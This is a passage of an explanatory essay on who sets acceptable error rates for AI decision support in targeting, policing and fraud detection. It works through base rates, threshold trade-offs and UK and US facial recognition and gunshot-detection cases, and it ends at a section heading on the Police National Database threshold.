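# Who sets acceptable error rates for AI decision support in military targeting, policing and benefits fraud detection

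## What does it mean to accept an error rate?

A decision support system is software that recommends a person, an object or a claim for action and leaves the formal decision to a human. Armies use these systems to propose targets, police forces to pick out the faces of wanted people in a crowd, and benefits agencies to choose which claims to investigate. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the military kind as tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for decision-makers at every level of command. Error rates are calculated the same way whether a system learns its rule from past examples (machine learning), applies rules that officials wrote by hand, or compares two databases and reports where the records disagree.

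Every such system identifies some of the wrong people. An organisation that keeps using one accepts some amount of this error, which is its error tolerance. The tolerance may be a number in a policy document, but if nobody wrote it down, an outsider has to reconstruct it from the software's settings, the size of the investigating team and the rules for acting on a recommendation.

A system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person or object that it flags but should have left alone. A false negative, or miss, is one that it should have flagged but did not.

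### One tool and 100,000 people

Suppose a tool examines 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are people the agency has good reason to look for. The base rate, which is the share of everyone examined who belongs to that group, is 1%. The tool flags 900 of the 1,000 and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 990 of the other 99,000. The false positive rate, which is the share of those other people who are flagged, is therefore also 1%.

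Of the 1,890 people the tool flags, 990 are flagged wrongly, so the share of wrong flags (the false discovery rate) is 52%. If the false positive rate were 10%, the tool would flag 9,900 people wrongly and the same 900 correctly, and 92% of the flags would be wrong. The false positive rate and the share of wrong flags differ so much because people who should not be flagged outnumber those who should by 99 to one. Even a small fraction of the larger group can therefore outnumber the people flagged correctly.

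Developers and operators tend to look at different figures. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes an imaginary cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It raises the alarm for 90 of the 100 and for only 5% of the harmless items, which its developers would probably regard as good performance. Its operators get 590 alarms, of which only 15% are correct. Operators in that position start to ignore the alarms. Cazares cites a warship off Bahrain in 1987 on which someone had switched off the audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him, replacing whatever balance of errors the designers had intended with his own. The radar operator was looking away when the visual warning of an Iraqi jet came up, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

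This is why "90% accurate" means nothing until one knows what the 90% is a percentage of. In the example with the 10% false positive rate, the tool flags 90% of the people sought, leaves 90% of everyone else unflagged, and is right about 90,000 of the 100,000 people, which is also 90%. A vendor could truthfully call it 90% accurate in any of these senses, and 92% of its flags would still be wrong. If the phrase meant that nine flags in ten are right, the tool would wrongly flag 100 people for the same 900 finds, instead of 9,900. The same question of what is being measured applies to the 90% figure that journalists reported for target selection in Gaza.

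Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a particularly bad guide when the thing sought is rare. In the example, software that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) gives a less extreme case, in which an imaginary analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to look at 100. A tool with 98% accuracy leads the analyst to three useful images a day, while a tool with 99% accuracy leads to one. The second tool is more accurate because it rarely flags anything, but it picks up only 10% of the useful images, compared with 62% for the first.

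For some systems, nobody can calculate a false positive rate. The calculation requires a count of the things the system correctly left alone. A sensor that sweeps a road for buried bombs has no fixed count, because the number depends on whether the road is divided into sections of ten metres or one centimetre. Developers of these systems instead report false alarms per hour, per metre or per square kilometre. Cazares notes that defence documents sometimes treat that measure, the false positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct as interchangeable.

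### Moving the threshold

Many tools give each person a score and flag those who score above a threshold. Ish and colleagues compare the threshold to a knob. Turning it down means the tool finds more of the people sought but also wrongly flags more of the others, and turning it up does the reverse. Suppose the tool in the example has three settings, and the one already described is the middle one.

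| Setting | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 300 | 200 | 22% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 990 | 52% |
| Loose | 970 | 30 | 4,950 | 84% |

None of these rows is the correct choice in a technical sense. Moving from strict to middle finds 200 more people and wrongly flags 790 more, or about four for each extra person found. Moving from middle to loose finds another 70 but adds 3,960 wrong flags, or about 57 for each. An agency that chooses the middle row is acting as if a miss were between about 4 and 57 times as bad as a wrong flag, though it may never have discussed the matter. To reduce both errors at once, it would need a better tool or better data, because changing the threshold only trades one error for the other.

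### The cost rule

The exchange can be made exact. Let p be the probability that a given person is one of those sought. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging this person goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person alone goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

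(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and rearranging gives the rule: flag when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss, the probability threshold for flagging a case is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, it is 0.1. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that a classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost. Setting thresholds this way is now routine engineering. The documentation of scikit-learn, a free machine learning library, has a worked example that tunes a classifier's threshold to costs the user supplies.

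The rule can also be used to infer an agency's priorities from its threshold. An agency that flags at a probability of 0.2 is treating a wrong flag as a quarter as bad as a miss, whatever it says publicly. Someone who believes a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss should reject every row of the table above. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, even the strict setting causes 300 units through misses and 1,800 through wrong flags, while switching the tool off causes only 1,000, all through misses.

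All this requires the score to be a real probability, so that about 90 of every 100 people who score 0.9 are in fact people sought. Many scores are not probabilities. A similarity score of 0.6 between two photographs, for example, does not mean a 60% chance that they show the same person. The harms from the two kinds of error also have to be comparable. Ish and colleagues think this plausible in advertising, where both can be measured in dollars, but doubtful in intelligence work. Their example is a missile warning system, where a false alarm disrupts a base's normal operations and a miss leads to deaths, and there is no common unit for adding the two. In policing and benefits, the errors also harm different people. A false positive harms the person wrongly investigated, while a miss harms the agency or the public, and the agency usually decides how to weigh these harms.

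Criminal law has had a rough version of the cost rule for centuries. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". High courts in American states still disagree about the right number. If Blackstone's ratio means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the rule gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91% certainty. The ratio can also mean that a good system wrongly acquits ten people for each person it wrongly convicts. These are different demands, because the number of errors of each kind depends on the base rate and the quality of the evidence as well as on the threshold. On the second reading, the tool in the example almost exactly reverses Blackstone's ratio at its middle setting, wrongly flagging 990 people and missing 100.

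That comparison is a little unfair, because a flag is not a conviction. How bad a false positive is depends on what happens next. It could lead to a letter asking a claimant for a payslip, a stop in the street or an air strike, so a threshold that is reasonable for one use may be indefensible for another, even if the software is identical.

Armies also set civilian casualty limits, which are easy to mistake for error tolerances. A civilian casualty limit is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. It concerns the people near the target, not the chance that the target is the wrong person. If a farmer alone in a field is misidentified as a target, the strike's expected civilian toll could be recorded as zero.

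### Five ways to set a tolerance

An organisation can end up with an error tolerance without doing any of this arithmetic. In practice, the tolerance usually comes from some combination of a score threshold, a quota, a test's pass mark, a rule about proof, and the choice of whom to scan.

A score threshold is the most visible way to accept an error rate, since somebody has to enter a number, as police forces do when they configure facial recognition. But the number can be the vendor's default, and a customer who leaves it unchanged has accepted the error rate that comes with it.

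A quota based on staffing also sets the threshold for flagging a claim. If a team can investigate 500 claims a month, the agency takes the 500 highest scores, and the lowest of those becomes the threshold. There is a reasonable argument for this approach. Ish and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a tool that directs an analyst's attention works best when it flags exactly as many items as the analyst can review, and they describe the tool as spending a "fixed budget of false positives". But the false positives they consider take up an analyst's time. When the item under review is a person, a false positive also harms that person, and the staffing plan doesn't account for that harm. A quota can even guarantee errors. If the agency had to flag 2,000 people in a population with only 1,000 worth finding, at least half the flags would be wrong however good the software was.

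When an organisation buys or approves a system, it sets pass marks for the percentage of threats the system must detect and the percentage of false alarms allowed. Cazares leaves it to the programme manager, the official responsible for the purchase, to decide what counts as good, and observes that missing ten threats in 100 may be an acceptable risk for one system and unacceptable for another. The share of flags that are wrong in a test depends heavily on the mix of people tested. If the example tool is tested on 1,000 people who are sought and 1,000 who are not, it flags 900 correctly and ten wrongly, so about 1% of its flags are wrong. In the field, with the same detection and false positive rates, 52% of its flags are wrong. Cazares accepts tests with an artificial half-and-half mix because they are cheap, provided that someone then recalculates the results for a realistic base rate.

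Small tests leave a system's true accuracy uncertain. In an illustration by Ish and colleagues, a system that labels 72 of 100 test images correctly might have a true accuracy anywhere between 62.5% and 80%, so a pass mark of 70% may let through a system whose true accuracy is lower. A larger test does not help if the test images are unlike those the system will process in use.

A loose threshold can be harmless if enough proof is required before anyone acts on a flag, and a strict one can be dangerous if little is required. Cazares adds a second, more expensive scanner to the cargo example, which examines only the 590 items that the cheap one picked out. It raises 108 alarms, 88 of them right. The share of right alarms rises from 15% to 81%, but two more threats are missed, 12 in all. In many systems the second stage is a person, and the result then depends on the share of false positives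 that reviewers catch before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught half of the 990 wrong flags in the agency example, the agency would still act against 495 people wrongly. The share that reviewers actually catch has to be measured, because a rule that merely requires a human signature does not ensure that they catch half.

The least obvious way to change the share of flags that are wrong is to change who is scanned. With the tool and its threshold unchanged, at 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate, scanning a group of 100,000 that includes 10,000 people sought produces 9,000 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so 9% of flags are wrong. If only 100 people in the group are sought, the tool produces 90 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so 92% are wrong. In the original group, where 1,000 were sought, the share was 52%. A tenfold fall in the base rate from that level therefore raises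 the share of wrong flags as much as the earlier tenfold rise in the false positive rate did. Yet the choice of group looks like an operational decision about where to park a van or which claimants to include, and the person who makes it may not know that it affects error.

### Whose judgement is it?

If the threshold depends on how bad each error is, then choosing it is a value judgement, which raises the question of whether engineers should make it. Philosophers of science had this argument long before the software existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses without complete proof, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison requires much more confidence than accepting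 that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner thought the same held for conventional significance levels in statistics, where a 5% level means a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty.

Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same argument. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor inoculating children needs to be surer of this than a vet inoculating pet monkeys. No single verdict of "accepted" can be right for both, and the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey therefore argued that the scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each apply their own values, rather than accept or reject hypotheses.

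This division of labour is attractive for decision support. The developer supplies calibrated scores, and the agency, which is accountable to others, decides that a score of 0.3 is enough to send a letter and 0.95 is enough to stop a payment. The argument seems correct as a case against developers building one fixed cut-off into a product for every customer.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who announces a probability of 0.8 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so must still decide how sure is sure enough. Jeffrey replied that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the problem among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without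 attaching a probability.

Douglas (2000) gave the more damaging answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, based on what scientists do before they have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats dosed with dioxin, on which regulators relied heavily. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in the last round disagreed so often that they classified slides by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, while calling them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. Each habit favours one kind of error, with consequences for public health or for industry, and a regulator who receives only the final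 count cannot tell which habit produced it.

Douglas supports blinding in general, but points out that hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists, so that any leaning affected all groups alike, could not fully work here because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. The same problem arose in interpreting the data, which were compatible with either the existence or the absence of a safe dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set permitted levels about a hundred times higher than countries such as the United States, which assumed none.

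Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed as it stood, but repairs it and concludes that advisers cannot avoid value judgements even when they only communicate results. Others would like to confine values to a separate, explicit decision analysis and keep risk estimation neutral. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that no formal method can resolve some of the trade-offs in research.

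Douglas's point applies to software that flags people. A fraud model learns from past cases that somebody labelled as fraud or as honest mistake, and some of those cases were borderline. If the people labelling them treated doubtful cases as fraud, every score the model later produces overestimates the likelihood of real fraud. An official who carefully weighs the harm of a wrong accusation and chooses a threshold of 0.9 may then accept far more wrong accusations than he intended. He cannot tell this from the scores and could discover it only by finding out how the cases were labelled.

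## Who sets the error rates of police technology?

Police forces in England and Wales have published enough about live facial recognition to show who sets the acceptable error rate and why. A camera, usually on a van, films people walking past. Software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for, and scores the similarity. When a score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures and decides whether an officer should approach the person. Police call a false positive a false alert.

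### One in a thousand

The national figure for false alerts comes from *Key performance metrics*, guidance first published on 22 March 2022 by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. It puts the rate at 0.1% or less (1 in 1,000) of the people passing the camera "in most scenarios". The only basis the College gives is "operational experience to date". The guidance cites no study and does not explain why the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than, say, 1 in 500.

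The figure may be based on how older software performed. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use NEC's NeoFace software. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) notes that earlier versions wrongly flagged about 1 person in 1,000 over four deployments, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images, and recognised about 72% of the watchlisted people who walked past. There is no proof that the College took its limit from this record. If it did, the limit is based on what the software could do at the time rather than on the harm a false alert does.

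The College leaves the acceptable number of false alerts to the senior officer responsible for the technology in each force, "in light of the force's use case", so the figure does not bind forces as a statute would. Forces have nevertheless come to treat it as firmer than that. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary of how the force chose its settings, calls the figure a "national requirement". Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, the same force's review of how the technology affects different groups, calls it a national and legal requirement. Within Essex Police the figure now has the status of a rule, because the force's senior responsible officer adopted it.

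The College's figure is a very loose limit. By February 2026, Essex had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments and recorded 350 positive alerts and four false ones. The limit would have allowed 2,586 false alerts. If the force had recorded that many while finding the same 350 people, 88% of its alerts would have been wrong, and the College sets no limit on that share.

The College also understates the effect of the watchlist, advising that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass the camera and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, uses a different rule in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Under that rule, when the false alert rate is small, a watchlist ten times as long produces ten times as many false alerts, so doubling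 the watchlist has the same effect as doubling the crowd. An officer who adds names to the list therefore raises the error rate the force accepts, even if the threshold stays the same.

The authorising officer who approves each deployment also sets the threshold. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) describes this officer as usually a superintendent or above. Under the procedure that Essex Police (2026) follows, the officer must record a minimum threshold, ordinarily at or above the value at which tests detect no bias. The officer may lower it if the intelligence supports doing so, but must give full written reasons. A chief officer is told of the plan beforehand and can veto it, and in an urgent case an inspector may authorise the deployment. Nobody outside the force has to approve the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial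 recognition* reports that the Labour MP Dawn Butler noted in late 2024 that police can lower thresholds without judicial oversight.

### From 0.6 to 0.64

Mansfield's study, which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) carried out for the Metropolitan and South Wales police, gave the two forces their first solid basis for choosing a setting. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walked past the cameras about ten times each during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL then ran the recorded video against a watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs, to measure how often the software recognised them, and against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, to measure how often it mistook the volunteers for somebody else.

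Mansfield summarised the results at a threshold of 0.6 because that was the software's default. NeoFace recognised 89% of the volunteers at that setting. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Seven volunteers had at least one false match against the full set of custody photographs at 0.6, one did at 0.62, and none did at 0.64. False matches increased below 0.6, and at 0.58 and 0.56 Black volunteers had more of them than Asian or white volunteers, by a statistically significant margin. Mansfield therefore recommended 0.6 or above "where operationally possible".

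The vendor's default thus became the police minimum, after a laboratory had tested it and found no reason to reject it. The Metropolitan Police used at least 0.6 and moved to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales also uses 0.64 and allows officers to go lower only with a full rationale. In the laboratory's 2023 study, 0.64 is only the threshold at which false matches disappeared, although Biometric Update describes it as the laboratory's recommended setting. A force has an obvious reason to choose 0.64 if it wants to tell the public that testers saw no false matches at its threshold. But the test included only 400 people, too few to show that there would be no false matches when the cameras scan millions.

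The same threshold then spread to immigration enforcement along with the police equipment. In late 2025, the Home Office ran a trial at the port of Holyhead to find people who had returned to Britain in breach of a deportation order. Immigration Enforcement (2025) planned the trial around the College's definitions, with staff and equipment from South Wales and Greater Manchester police. The government's record, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), gives the threshold for each session as 0.64. It also shows that the watchlist grew from 1,942 images in the first session to 4,867 a fortnight later. By NPL's scaling rule, that growth alone multiplied the expected false alert rate by two and a half.

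### Essex and the number 55

Essex Police bought a different product, made by the Israeli company Corsight, which scores matches from 1 to 100. The force relied on American test results provided by the supplier when choosing it. In July 2024 it ran its own two-day trial, in which police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past the camera. Jennings records that the trial produced no false positives at a threshold of 45, and that the force set the threshold at 55 for every deployment as a precaution. Because of this trial, Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, was not quite right to complain that Essex had deployed "a system they had not even tested", but two days of testing on police officers could hardly reveal errors that occur once in tens of thousands of faces.

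Essex Police had promised in an earlier impact assessment to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across groups. Campaigners pointed out that this figure came from the NEC test, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Essex uses Corsight's software, and the two companies' scores are not on the same scale. For the same reason, Essex's threshold of 55 does not show that it is laxer than London, which uses 0.64. In NPL's tests, the Corsight software at 55 performed almost exactly like the NEC software at 0.6. Each recognised 89% of the volunteers, and Corsight wrongly flagged 1 in 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000.

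Essex commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to test the system live. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and its recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that false positives were extremely rare, but that four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was a quarter Black. If errors fell at random, four or more out of six would be Black less than 4% of the time, and the researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. They suggested lowering the threshold, which would let the system recognise more people overall.

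Deployments stopped on 26 August 2025. The force attributes the pause to the Cambridge findings, but Jennings also links it to three false positives in the nine days before. An earlier one occurred in Southend in October 2024. On its website, Essex Police blames poor-quality watchlist images for all four, but by Jennings's account the photograph behind the false alert of 23 August was of reasonable quality. That match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The photograph behind the alert of 26 August was a side view of a missing child, in a file more than twice the recommended size, and the match scored 75.46, above any threshold that anyone has proposed.

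The Southend error led staff to replay the day's footage, which contained 39,401 faces, with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. The system picked out nine people instead of five. The additional four looked like people on the watchlist, though staff comparing the pictures could not be certain they were the same people. The lower setting may therefore have found almost twice as many wanted people that day. However, nobody had stopped the four to check their identities, and false positives from good software would also look like people on the watchlist.

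Pressure from outside bodies influenced what Essex Police did next. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had recommended that the force also commission NPL to advise on the threshold. In November 2025 the force took the two conflicting sets of results to the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025). This advisory body told the force to ignore neither set and suggested that the two research teams meet to work out why their results differed. In March 2026 the public learned of the pause from an audit by the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. The commissioner's office wrote that the force must reduce the risks before deploying the technology again, as Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported.

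NPL had reused the 2022 video and custody photographs. With the threshold at 55, it found that the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between its overall figure of 89% and Cambridge's 51% is harder to dismiss. NPL compared each volunteer with a custody-standard photograph taken the same day, and all five days were bright and sunny. Real watchlists contain old pictures, and police also use the cameras in winter. The Cambridge figure comes from the force's own cameras, so it is probably the better guide to how many wanted people an Essex van misses. NPL's test is the better guide to how false alerts change with the threshold, because it used a much larger set of custody photographs.

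After receiving two reports, Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, about settings below 50, above 55 and at 51. According to the force's published paraphrase of his reply, he advised against going below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and against going above 55 because of the risk of missing dangerous offenders. He said the force could go down to 51, but that a 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% rise in the proportion of false alarms.

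Essex Police decided to keep the setting at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. An authorising officer had chosen that setting in 2024, before either study existed. Jennings, who wrote the assessment defending it, is himself an authorising officer. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reported that, by the company's count, the system then scanned 353,000 faces without a false match.

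### What is the 0.23% a share of?

The adviser's two percentages can't be compared directly because they are shares of different groups. The 1.7% is a share of the watchlisted people who walk past. The 0.23% could in principle be a share of all alerts or of all passers-by, and it is unclear from the published paraphrase which is meant.

The adviser's 0.23% is almost certainly the additional share of passers-by not on the watchlist whom the system would flag, measured with a watchlist of 180,000 images. With a watchlist of that size, NPL found that the software wrongly flagged 0.17% of people at a threshold of 55 and 0.52% at 50. It also found that the rate roughly halves with each 3.5-point increase in the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 should therefore raise the rate to about 0.38%, an increase of 0.21 percentage points, which is close to the adviser's figure.

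Essex uses about 2,000 images, a ninetieth of that number. In a crowd of 10,000 people, lowering the threshold to 51 would add 23 false alerts with the test watchlist but only about 0.26 with the Essex watchlist, or one for every 40,000 people. It would also identify very few additional people. Essex recorded 350 positive alerts in 2.59 million faces, or about 1.4 per 10,000. If the system recognised 89% of the watchlisted people who passed, there were about 1.5 of them in every 10,000 faces. Recognising another 1.7% of them would add 0.026 identifications per 10,000, so the lower threshold would add about ten false alerts for each additional person found.

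The table applies the same calculation to all 2.59 million faces. It uses NPL's rates, scaled to 2,000 images, and the adviser's increments for the row at 51.

| Threshold | Watchlisted people found | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 340 | 14 |
| 55 | 350 | 49 |
| 51 | 357 | 115 |
| 50 | 359 | 149 |
| 45 | 368 | 345 |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 would have prevented about 34 false alerts but missed ten more people on the watchlist, or between three and four false alerts prevented for each person missed. Someone who keeps the threshold at 55 rather than raising it to 60 or lowering it to 51 is acting as if missing a person on the watchlist were between three and ten times as bad as a false alert. That range is defensible when a false alert usually means a short conversation in the street. But Essex has not published such a ratio, so the public has had only two percentages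 to debate, and they cannot be compared directly.

The calculation also fits Essex's record poorly. At 55 it predicts 49 false alerts, but Essex recorded four. NPL's rate is based on only seven false alerts from three volunteers, so the true rate could be much lower. None of the three was white, and Essex is mostly white. The force may also have undercounted. At least three of its four recorded errors ended with an officer approaching the wrong person, which would be strange if operators were catching and logging most false alerts before that stage. The force's website also lists a 2026 deployment with no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, which should be impossible.

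If the figure of four false alerts is right, the case for a setting of 51 is much stronger. False alerts would rise in the same proportion as in the laboratory, from four to about nine, and the force would find about seven more people. That is less than one extra false alert for each extra person found, so anyone who thinks a missed offender is at least as bad as a mistaken stop should want the lower setting. Better records of dismissed alerts would do more to settle the matter than another laboratory study.

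The force's website shows how easily these rates are misreported to the public. It gives the likelihood of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The force has combined NPL's result for a watchlist of 180,000 with NPL's estimate for a watchlist of 1,800, and the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

### When is a threshold fair?

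Essex defends 55 mainly as the "equitable" setting. In NPL's technical sense, the software is equitable if differences between groups are either not statistically significant or of no consequence to the people affected. One thing NPL considers in judging consequence is whether the worst-affected group's false alert rate exceeds the College's 1 in 1,000. The College justified that figure in 2022 by operational experience, and NPL now uses it as a threshold for racial fairness.

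The limit is generous. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 1,800 images, NPL expects the software to wrongly flag about 1 Black woman in 3,700. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged no white women, even with a watchlist of 180,000. The difference across groups is statistically significant, but the setting passes because 1 in 3,700 is below the limit. It fails with a watchlist of 18,000. Essex's watchlists are close to 1,800 images, so by NPL's criteria the force could have lowered its threshold to 50, or even 45, and still called the system equitable.

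At a threshold of 55, the software passes for a different reason. Only three people had false alerts, which NPL says is too few to reveal any difference between groups. The observed rates, against 180,000 images, were 0.54% for Black volunteers and zero for white volunteers. A stricter threshold produces fewer errors, which makes it harder for a test of this size to prove that they fall unevenly. In its summary, the force presents this as a finding that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark about the four Black people among the six.

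Reducing one racial disparity can worsen another, and more data would not remove that conflict. In NPL's results, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrows the gap between the recognition rates of Black and white men from eight percentage points to five. It also raises the false alert rate for Black women from 0.83% to 5.02% against the large watchlist, while the rate for white women stays at zero. The Cambridge team favoured a lower setting because it was worried that a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted white man. Someone worried about innocent Black women being stopped should favour a higher one. NPL leans towards the second concern, arguing that false alerts generally affect people more than missed identifications do. Choosing a threshold therefore involves judging whose interests come first, and in Essex a police superintendent made that judgement with advice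 from a scientist and a voluntary committee.

### Sales terms and settlements in the United States

The United States has no national error-rate figure like the College's for its roughly 18,000 police agencies. The figures come from vendors or contracts, and sometimes a lawsuit leads to a rule about evidence instead.

A vendor's recommendation can have little effect on how police use its product, as Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, shows. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used it to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At Amazon's default match threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for everyday uses and that it advised police to use at least 95%, a recommendation it soon raised to 99%. Nothing in the product enforced either figure. The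 sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it used no threshold. Its officers received the five closest matches to each photograph. Amazon suspended police use of the service in June 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

Returning a list of the closest matches is much riskier than using a threshold. The suspect will probably be near the top of the list if their picture is in the database, but if it isn't, the software still returns its five best candidates, all of them innocent of the crime. Police commonly use such lists when they search stored photographs for an unknown suspect, and Mansfield's tests of these searches also used no threshold. Britain's Police National Database does use one, though police reversed a move to a stricter setting.

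In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a blurry still from the shop's camera had returned an old driving licence photograph of him, and a security contractor who had only seen the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The June 2024 settlement of his lawsuit forbids Detroit police to arrest anyone on the basis of a facial recognition result, or a lineup that follows directly from one, without independent evidence, but it sets no threshold or maximum error rate. It also requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

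The lineup clause addresses a risk created by software that searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance. The search can return an innocent person who looks very like the culprit, and a witness may then choose that person in good faith. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) studies this problem experimentally. The settlement sets no limit on wrong matches but requires detectives to find other evidence before they act. That may protect people better than a stricter threshold would, but it binds only one city, and it exists because the city chose to settle. Another woman whom Detroit police wrongly accused, in a carjacking case, lost her lawsuit.

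Federal immigration officers, by contrast, have lowered the standard of proof. Since 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and reported that it searched about 200 million images. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told his committee that they treated a match as a definitive determination of a person's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. A government inventory of AI systems listed NEC as the app's vendor in January 2026.

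NEC also supplies London and South Wales, so a rough comparison is possible. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 images, its British version produced one false match for every 6,000 people scanned. At the same rate per image, a scan against 200 million images would return about three false matches on average. ICE must therefore use a much stricter threshold or search a smaller part of the database. As of early 2026 it had published neither the threshold nor an error rate, so an officer on the street who treats a result as definitive cannot know how often it is wrong.

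ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire and directs police to it. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, has typically promised cities 90% accuracy in its contracts. In a 2017 trial in San Francisco, a ShotSpotter analyst testified that the company's sales and marketing department, not its engineers, had put together the guarantee, which was then 80%.

New York City's comptroller, the city's elected auditor, examined what the promise covered in June 2024. The company met its 90% target in almost every borough, because the target measured only missed shootings. In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed a shooting after only about 13% of alerts. The contract limited false negatives but not false positives, which took up officers' time and exposed residents to officers who expected an armed suspect.

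In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general similarly found that only 9.1% of 50,176 alerts over 17 months had led police to evidence of a gun crime. Some of the other alerts were also correct, since people who fire guns often leave before the police arrive and sometimes pick up the cartridges, and the company objected to critics who counted every unconfirmed alert as an error. But this uncertainty favours the vendor, because a city cannot enforce a false positive limit if nobody can establish afterwards which alerts were false, and a guarantee that counts only proven mistakes is easier to meet when proof is hard to find. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, while New York renewed its contract that December.

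## Why did British police reverse a stricter facial recognition threshold?

British police forces share an intelligence system, the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, from a shop's CCTV or a witness's phone, can search these photographs for the same face. Software from the company Cognitec scores each photograph's similarity to the picture and returns the highest-scoring ones above a threshold. A trained operator reviews them and sends the investigating officer any that seem to match. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the results of a laboratory test of the software.

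A false positive in a database search can make someone a suspect because their custody photo resembles the person police are looking for. They may not know why they are a suspect, and unlike someone wrongly flagged while walking past a live camera, they may be hundreds of miles away.

### A stricter setting for about a month

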